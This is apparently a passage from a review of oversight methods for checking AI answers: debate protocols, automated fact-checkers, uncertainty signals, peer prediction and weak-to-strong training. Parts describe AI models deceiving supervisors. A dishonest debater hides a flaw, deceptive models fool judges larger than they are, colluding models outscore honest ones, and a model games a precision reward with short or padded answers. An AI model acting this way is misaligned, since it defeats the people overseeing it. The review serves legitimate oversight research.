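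The main requirement is that the debaters can produce a complete argument and that a careful person could check every step, given enough time. This prevents obfuscation because the opposing debater can go through the steps himself. It also gives up much of the appeal of debate, which was that the debaters could leave most of the argument unwritten and expand only the disputed part. For many factual questions, probably nobody could write out a complete argument that can be checked this way.

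Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the last step, human judgement settles what is true. Alice earns points for correctly predicting Bob's errors, with more points for larger errors.

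Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 points and she gains very little from having hidden the flaw.

An honest Alice needs some protection as well, since Bob could doubt everything slightly and bring down any argument that depends on every part being right. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

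> chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a number that should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of them did, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. That is a quarter of the favourable ones, which gives ρ = 4. For an argument in which all of 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100, because any single failure overturns it.

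Under these rules, an honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim correctly and find a stable way to break down the question. Bob doesn't need much more computing power than a dishonest Alice to keep her from winning, even if her argument is unstable. This second guarantee applies on average over many questions, so individual mistakes can still get through. It also assumes that training leads to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best response. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

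The drawback is that the rules reject some true answers. If Alice knows the right answer but can support it only with a delicate argument, her answer is rejected because her argument can't be distinguished from a false one with the same structure. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Alice again lists her subclaims and states which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with the odds weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each one. If Alice reports that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her when most of them don't, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she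 counts in her favour. A random pick from those has at least a one in four chance of exposing an error. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so she loses.

In an argument with *d* levels, the chance of catching a false conclusion in one run is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Each run needs at most one human judgement, whereas checking every item would take nearly a million if each claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. However, Alice still has to be able to answer every subclaim. Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do substantially better on these problems if it can only ask people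 for verdicts, without knowing how they reach them.

### The judge's time

Human attention is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count it in bits, the ones and zeros in which a computer would store the debate. In their procedure, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one step that he claims is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs that went into it. For a computation with *s* steps, the total is at most

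> log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, which comes to about 23 for a million steps. All but three of those bits are the pointer, so the judge really checks only one step. The paper proves that every problem debate can decide efficiently needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

It puts the number of bits the judge must read at around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but that looks more like the minimum. If the computation takes a billion billion steps, the formula allows up to 63, which is still very few. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a bit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models come close to this efficiency.

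The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, because it doesn't include the time a non-expert needs to understand what they read. The sentence about the 612 participants takes a few seconds to read, but understanding why it refutes Alice's answer could take much longer.

### Proofs and observations

A judge can settle a dispute about a proof by checking a step on the page, but a dispute about an observation depends on a record of something that happened elsewhere. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. The doubly-efficient theorem can accommodate some observations, since what it treats as human judgement may also include search results or sensor readings. However, these must be available during the debate, and the judge must be able to rely on them.

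Some factual disputes meet that condition better than others. An argument about the time limit for a deposit claim can end at the current statute, whose wording sets the limit. The tarvexine debate ends at a sentence in a report, which is only evidence of what happened to 612 patients. If the trial's staff recorded the attacks carelessly, that sentence could be false without either debater being able to show it. They could also argue about the raw data or the audit of the clinic, but eventually they reach a document that the judge has to take on trust.

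Arguments from observation tend to be more stable than long proofs, because a conclusion that rests on many studies can survive several bad ones, while a proof fails if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future procedures might have a computer check the mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the empirical ones.

The calculation with ρ = 4 nevertheless assumes a complete list of studies and agreement that the majority decides. If Alice listed only the favourable trials, every subclaim could be true and the conclusion false. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people can easily check that a breakdown is valid, meaning that the right answers to the parts give the right answer to the whole. But a non-expert may be unable to tell whether a list of trials is complete, or whether a vote is a sensible way to combine one large trial with nine small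 ones. Irving and colleagues had the same worry about pooling evidence. They thought debate would work when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

Picking studies at random also doesn't help if they share a fault that the judge can't see. Suppose every tarvexine trial identified migraines with the same unreliable questionnaire. Bob could pick any number of trials, and the judge would approve each one. If Bob knew the questionnaire was unreliable, he could object to it, but the judge would then have to decide between two accounts of how doctors should diagnose a migraine.

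## The case for automated fact-checking, with people on the doubtful cases

Automated fact-checking needs people much less often than debate, which needs a judge for every disputed answer. A model with a search engine checks each statement, and people check only those where the model's confidence is low. One reason to limit human checking is its cost. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check a single AI-written biography of 110 to 155 words against Wikipedia. If people and models make different mistakes, dividing the work sensibly could also give more accurate results than either would alone.

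### From an answer to a list of verdicts

A typical checker first splits the answer into atomic claims, statements that someone could check separately. In Min and colleagues' data, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so one verdict per sentence would often be too crude. The checker then rewrites each claim to make sense without the surrounding text, searches for evidence, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score.

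Models seem to be good at splitting answers into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims, of which one misstated the original answer and 13 were unclear when read on their own. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a checker for veterinary answers, reports problems with the splitting in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed the scores of those passages by only 0.07 on average.

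Rewriting involves more of a trade-off. When *TriQua* (2026) compared several checkers, VeriScore's claims stood alone best but followed less reliably from the original text. The deposit answer tells the man, "You have six years to bring a claim." If the checker rewrites this as "A tenant has six years to bring a claim", it assumes he is a tenant, and no later step will check that assumption.

Some newer designs are meant to limit the damage. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to skip any sentence it can't make self-contained, and to work out how the claims relate to each other before separating them. *ElementCheck* (2026) relies less on splitting and checks factual elements within each sentence instead.

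### Two ways to score the deposit answer

Suppose a checker has access to the current statute, the published court decisions and *The Renter's Handbook*. It checks six claims and skips the opening promise of a full refund, because no source covers this man's case.

| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Section 12 requires a landlord who keeps part of a deposit to send an itemised list | Supported |
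| The landlord must send the list within 30 days of the move | Supported |
| A landlord who sends no list loses the right to keep anything | Supported |
| The Court of Appeal confirmed this rule in *Harlow v. Dent* (2009) | Not supported |
| A tenant has six years to bring a claim | Not supported |
| *The Renter's Handbook* advises claiming interest | Supported |

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the share of claims that the chosen source supports:

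> f(answer) = (supported atomic claims) / (all atomic claims)

Here that is 4/6, or 67%. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Legal advice fits them badly, because the time limit matters far more to this man than the interest does.

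FActScore also ignores how much an answer leaves out. A reply consisting of one true sentence scores 100%. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search and uses a score called F1@K to address this. *HalluLens* (2025) describes F1@K as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall based on the length of answer that people prefer. If an answer contains *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, and *K* is the number of supported claims a reader would want, then

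> precision P = S / (S + N)
>
> recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
>
> F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With *K* = 10, the deposit answer has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.40, for a score of 0.50. The reply with one true sentence now scores only 0.18. But adding six more true statements about deposits to the deposit answer would raise its score to 0.91, even if none of them mentioned the unpaid rent. Recall here depends on how many true statements an answer contains, not on whether they include what the man needs.

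The choice of *K* can change which model looks better. *HalluLens* reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in one comparison, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 score was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 at *K* = 178.

SAFE's verdicts matched the human labels from Min and colleagues' study on 72% of about 16,000 claims. SAFE's developers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those 100 were typical, the human raters were wrong on about a fifth of all claims (0.28 × 0.76 ≈ 0.21). However, the developers were judging their own tool, and the raters had used only Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web.

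Min and colleagues' automated checker came within two percentage points of the human score for each model they tested when they used the best version of the checker for that model. But a close total doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. InstructGPT's true score was 42.5%, so a checker that flipped a coin for each claim would give it about 50% and be off by only 7.5 points. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by approving unsupported claims, so its totals were too high. Errors that cancel out are tolerable when ranking models, but an evaluator checking a statement about a drug dose needs the verdict on that statement to be right.

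### Newer checkers and their use in training

Researchers have since trained models to check claims. For *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built FENCE from a small open model, Llama 3 8B, using public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a claim. A larger model added a critique explaining each verdict and looked for further documents with Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. The researchers kept these additions only when the larger model's verdict matched the human one. They reasoned that any of these tools would be very unlikely to turn up support for a false claim. The six-year time limit would be an exception, because many old web pages still state it.

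Xie and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Across ten test sets, training raised the small model from 66.4% to 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Scores were much lower on claims from ExpertQA, where specialists judged answers to their own questions. FENCE did best with 60.3%, and the other 12 checkers and variants scored between 55.9% and 60.0%. These checkers were therefore close to guessing on the kind of material for which non-experts most need help. Noise in the experts' labels may explain part of the low scores, and current models would probably do better.

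FENCE can also improve the model that writes the answers. It checks several drafts claim by claim. When FENCE finds a false claim, the writing model corrects it if it appears to have information about the subject and deletes it otherwise. Training on the highest-scoring drafts raised the share of true claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies from 51% to 65%. The trained model wrote less about obscure people and more about well-known ones, which is sensible when it lacks information.

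A checker can also supply the reward directly while a model is training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first had to make VeriScore faster, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They also found that rewarding precision alone led to shorter answers, because one true claim is easier to produce than 50. Rewarding detail as well left room for irrelevance. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

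> F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

*F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are the weights on detail and general quality. On average over six test sets, the trained model's precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. But the evaluation used the original VeriScore, so it can't show whether the errors VeriScore misses also became rarer.

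*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. For short questions, the reward is meant to teach the model to say "I do not know" when it lacks the knowledge. An all-or-nothing reward makes long answers risky. If a checker judged claims separately and wrongly rejected 3% of true ones, a flawless answer with 30 claims would pass only 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a model trained to recognise truthful claims.

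### Can models find the errors that experts mark?

Testing a checker on expert-level errors requires answers in which experts have already marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), provides five such datasets, covering medical exam questions, science questions from GPQA, mathematics, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Models had to decide whether a solution or sentence was correct and identify any error. Another model judged whether their description of the error matched the expert's.

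These are the results for the subjects with human comparisons, leaving programming aside. The first score is F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Subject | Correct or flawed: best model | Correct or flawed: experts | Error identified: best model | Error identified: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| US law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
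| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The first version of the paper emphasised that experts still beat the top models on some tasks. The published version (2026) added newer models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the best model now matched or beat the experts on most of them. The main exception was Lojban, where every model except o3 fell well short of the experts. The medical comparison used only one clinician, on questions the researchers had selected for difficulty, and several clinicians together might have done much better. The law set contains only 40 answers, so its figures are uncertain.

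The science questions had no human comparison. Instead, Recchia and colleagues showed o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to find the first error, which it did 79% of the time. The best model without the correct solution found it 69% of the time. Models, like people, evidently miss some errors that they could find with an answer key. Scores were lowest on programming arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these, and human programmers did so in 26%.

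These results suggest that a shortage of expert-level knowledge is becoming less of a weakness for automated checkers. But the models in this study could read the whole solution, or the whole argument around a sentence, and a checker that judges isolated claims has less context.

### What checking claims one at a time leaves out

Suppose the developer uses the checker's verdicts to improve the deposit answer, removing *Harlow v. Dent* and correcting the time limit to two years. Every remaining claim is true and the FActScore is 100%, but the answer still applies a tenants' law to a lodger and leaves out the unpaid rent.

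Min and colleagues illustrate omission with a short biography of Mary I of England from their own material. Its facts are correct, and it explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. A checker could catch such gaps only if it had a list of what the answer should contain, which for advice usually means something like an expert's rubric.

Claims that are each true can also mislead when combined. "The largest trial of tarvexine followed 612 people" and "In that trial, attacks halved among women under 40" are both true of the invented migraine drug, but a reader who sees them together will probably conclude that the drug works. A checker that tests each claim separately will accept both. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit texts with intentional or implicit deception.

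The verdicts also depend on the source, because FActScore, like a citation check, measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and compared the results with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims in an answer and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The choice of source therefore seems to matter more for the claims a checker rejects, which evaluators care about most.

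Errors the checker shares with the writer are harder to catch. If a model learned the six-year limit from old web pages, a checker that finds the same pages will approve it. Suppose 20 of every 100 errors are shared, and the checker catches 80% of ordinary errors but only 20% of shared ones. It leaves 16 of each. Shared errors rise from a fifth of the total to half, so the remaining errors are harder to find by the same method.

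### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

If we could tell when an automated checker was likely to be wrong, people could concentrate on those cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

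The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected exact quotations, explained its reasoning for each claim and gave an overall verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of outputs that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence.

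The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. In the first round, 475 people judged the sentences using their own online research.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person, no help | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people, no help | 80.6% |
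| AI rater alone | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and evidence | 91.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the human majority, which is still below the AI rater.)

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, about one in seven. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the improvement may be slightly overstated, although sending people the doubtful cases helped at a range of thresholds below 74%.

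### Which kinds of help worked

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They divided a new set of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, always with a warning that it might be misleading.

Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that clearly improved their accuracy on the 280 sentences. People who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided people. Search results alone made almost no difference (68.7%), so the improvement probably came from the selected quotations.

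The reason is clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's verdict, shown or hidden, was right. Where it was right, people scored 71.3% unaided, 79.3% with the evidence, and 86% when they also saw the reasoning and verdicts, or 84% if the confidence score was added. Where the AI was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy (64.0% against 61.5% unaided), but adding reasoning and verdicts cut the odds of a correct judgement by roughly half. An overall verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning cut them by about 30%, while a verdict by itself had no statistically significant effect. In this experiment, then, people relied on the AI too much when reasoning or a confidence score made its verdict look better founded.

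Si and colleagues found the same pattern with passages and explanations, but here the AI was less accurate than the people it was advising. In a further test, raters relied on wrong verdicts just as much when they could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their judgements right.

One group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from working unaided, and they showed no sign of over-reliance. The researchers suspect that many ignored the material because it was twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a poor test of what debate could achieve.

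### How the benefit faded

Jain and colleagues repeated the most successful condition with 264 people to get enough judgements for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using these verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using verdicts from unaided people. But people from the earlier rounds could take part in this one, while the unaided people had been new to the task, so practice may account for some of the two-point difference.

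A later round makes this more likely. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set. When their majority vote decided the 280 doubtful sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3%. Showing the voters the evidence gave 90.5%, which is not a meaningful improvement. Seeing the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

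Dividing the work between the AI and people therefore worked better than using the AI to help people. A developer with experienced raters might do best to show them nothing from the checker, or only the quotations if those save time, though in this study every form of help made people slower. The best division of work could also change, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model and ordinary raters might beat a current one on fewer sentences.

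### When the checker is confidently wrong

People saw the 280 doubtful sentences but none of the other 1,638. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were in the sentences people didn't see, where the AI's error rate was nearly 8%. In the best version of the method, which was 91.3% accurate, these make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

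The AI's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that it was right about as often as they suggested. But even a well-calibrated checker will be wrong 8% of the time when it is 92% confident. Sending more sentences to the same people wouldn't help find those errors, because they were less accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was confident, so better raters would be needed.

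Confidence based on repeated runs is a particularly poor guide to errors that come from the sources. If the checker investigates the deposit time limit 50 times and finds the old web pages in 48 of those runs, it will approve "six years" with 96% confidence, and no person will look at the claim. A trivial claim will go to a rater instead if the search results for it conflict.

A developer could therefore also send cases to people for reasons other than the checker's low confidence. *VetScore* weights claims by risk in its score, and a developer could use the same idea to send every claim about a drug dose or a legal deadline to a specialist, however confident the checker is. Experts could also audit a random sample of confident verdicts to estimate how often they are wrong. Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence at a time, so neither they nor the AI had to look for omissions from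 the full answer.

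## The case for signals that do not depend on judging the answer

A lawyer, a quoted source, an opposing debater and a fact-checking program all help an evaluator judge whether an answer is right. When the evaluator still can't tell, another proposal is to look for signs of error in the model's behaviour or internal state. For example, an evaluator who knows nothing about a subject can still notice that a model answers the same question differently each time.

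Evaluators can use signals of this kind without knowing law or medicine, so the signals wouldn't necessarily get worse as models become more capable than the people who supervise them. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker already used such a signal when it sent people the sentences on which its repeated runs disagreed.

### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for one kind of error, which they call confabulation, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A confabulated claim is both wrong and arbitrary, so the model may well answer differently if asked again. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

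Their method takes ten answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Comparing the exact words wouldn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A language model therefore checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go into one group. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In the simpler of two versions, *p* is the share of answers in a group, and

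> semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a developer checks two claims from the deposit answer this way, asking ten times which case confirmed the rule about the 30-day list and ten times how long a tenant has to bring a claim.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which case confirmed the rule? | *Harlow v. Dent* (4), a second invented case (3), "I know of no such case" (2), a third invented case (1) | 1.28 |
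| How long does a tenant have? | Six years (10) | 0 |

The highest possible value for ten answers is 2.30, when no two agree. The method would flag the invented case but give the outdated time limit the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy isn't suited to errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, or to falsehoods that training has rewarded. If evaluators keep approving a particular false claim, training could make the model repeat it more consistently, which would make the claim harder to detect with this method.

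The method still worked better than the alternatives on ordinary questions. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, its average AUC was 0.79, so it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a detector trained on the model's internal state scored 0.69. The detector also did worse on kinds of questions it hadn't seen in training. The models were from 2023, and the share of errors that are arbitrary may be different in newer ones.

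For longer texts, the researchers split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim. This again beat asking GPT-4 directly. But the grouping sometimes went wrong. One model's answers about the launch of a television service were scored as uncertain because some gave the full date and others only the year.

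Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a test of how unusual an answer's words are compared with those in the model's other answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over admitting ignorance. If that is right, scoring rules that penalise guessing should reduce arbitrary errors, and errors the model makes consistently would make up a larger share of those that remain.

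### Cross-examining a model about its own claim

A false claim may also conflict with the model's other answers. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-examination to find such conflicts. One model, the examiner, generates questions about a claim for the model that made it. The examiner can follow up for up to five rounds and must then accept or reject the claim. In one example, the claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The examiner's questions were whether emperors commonly wore beards and whether any portrait showed Augustus with one. The answers undermined the claim, so the examiner rejected it.

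The examiner needs no outside source and can be a second copy of the same model. In a majority vote over three examinations, ChatGPT caught 76–84% of its own false claims across four sets of factual questions. Of the claims it rejected, 82–87% were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18–36% of the false claims.

Cohen and colleagues also had ChatGPT invent false answers on request. A single examination caught 84–98% of these, compared with 71–77% of its genuine mistakes. Some of the invented claims were silly (one put a French town in Antarctica), which probably explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that a model inventing an answer on request may still have the right answer available, which cross-examination can bring out, while a mistaken model may not.

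The researchers saw signs of this when they read 96 of the examinations. The model had given other wrong answers during questioning in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where the examiner caught it. In one example, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and gave the same number when asked directly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may hold a large set of false beliefs that agree with one another. The deposit time limit could easily be part of such a set, since old web pages that state the six-year limit may also contain examples and advice based on it.

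### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Comparing answers from several models might expose errors that only one of them makes. The simplest way is a majority vote, but that doesn't work well for long answers that differ in many details, and it can't settle a disagreement between two models. Peer prediction is a method from economics for getting people to report honestly when nobody can check what they say. It scores each answer by how much it helps predict the other answers.

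Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely it is that model B would write the answer it did, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A's score is

> ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

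and the models take turns in both roles. The paper calls the small model the "expert", but it doesn't have to know the subject, so "predictor" is a better name for it here.

If the predictor first gives B's answer a 5% chance, and reading A's answer raises this to 20%, A scores ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4. If A's answer is misleading and lowers the chance to 2%, A scores about −0.9. An answer that leaves the chance unchanged scores zero. The predictor also receives earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how A's answers relate to B's.

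To test this as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The predictor had only 135 million parameters and no training for the task. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when it was trained on direct ratings from a judge with seven billion parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

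Peer prediction was also better at telling honest models from deceptive ones when those models were far larger than the predictor. It still worked when they were more than 100 times larger, while judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom comparison. A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs an informant, but a juror who can't must rely on one, so an honest informant helps more and a lying one does more damage.

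But a small predictor is useful only under some conditions. In another test, the researchers measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. The answering models had 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
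| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are weak, partly because answers are scored only as right or wrong. But with the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones, and a judge of the same size did much better. The results for detecting deception were also uneven. Across 36 pairings of predictors and answering models, the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of the questions.

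The subject of the question matters even more for factual errors. When the researchers averaged scores within each field, the correlation between peer prediction and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general, the method worked better for reasoning than for knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' expectations differ less in scientific subjects. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the method would catch a false historical claim.

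The theory behind peer prediction offers only limited guarantees. It shows that if all the other models answer honestly, and everyone has the same expectations about how answers relate to one another, no model can expect a higher score by answering dishonestly. A second theorem does not require shared expectations, but it does require a large and varied group of models and predictors. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies. In one experiment with four models, the lying models scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. Results were better with a much smaller predictor, but they were mixed when three of the four models lied.

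In this theory, an honest answer is the one the model would give privately, and it may be false. Suppose most models have learned the old six-year time limit. An answer of "six years" then helps to predict the other models' answers, and a model that correctly answers "two years" may lose points. It could do better by explaining that parliament changed the law in 2022 and that many pages still give the old limit, because this would help the predictor guess the others' mistake. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about tricky problems, where someone who knows the answer can often guess where others will go wrong. But a model gets this advantage only if it knows about the common error and mentions it.

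### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A strong model trained on a non-expert's judgements might judge better than the non-expert if it already has the knowledge to do the task well and the judgements mainly show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. To estimate the best the larger model could do, they also trained it separately on correct labels.

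They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

> (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose a small model judges legal answers correctly 60% of the time, and a large one would reach 90% if it learned from correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% using the small model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. It is more accurate than the small model but still misjudges a quarter of the answers.

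In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when it learned standard language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. An extra training term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, typically raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poorer on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors, and worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, where the strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This last task is the closest of the three to RLHF, in which a reward model makes the same kind of prediction.

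The strong model can also learn its supervisor's mistakes, because training scores it higher for copying a wrong label than for correcting it. As with human ratings, scattered mistakes do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern. If the supervisor approves any legal answer that names a statute, the strong model can learn that rule and match the labels better than it would by judging the law correctly. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, simple training on the supervisor's labels would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, with no improvement over it.

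They saw part of this happen. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point required the correct answers. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that how well the student can do depends largely on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and that the student shouldn't train too long on the supervisor's labels.

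People may be worse supervisors than small models in one respect. Burns and colleagues point out that a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes easily, but it is less likely to have learned the mistakes of another model. The strong models' knowledge may also have been easier to bring out in these experiments than a superhuman model's would be, because the strong models' training text already contained examples of people doing similar tasks well.

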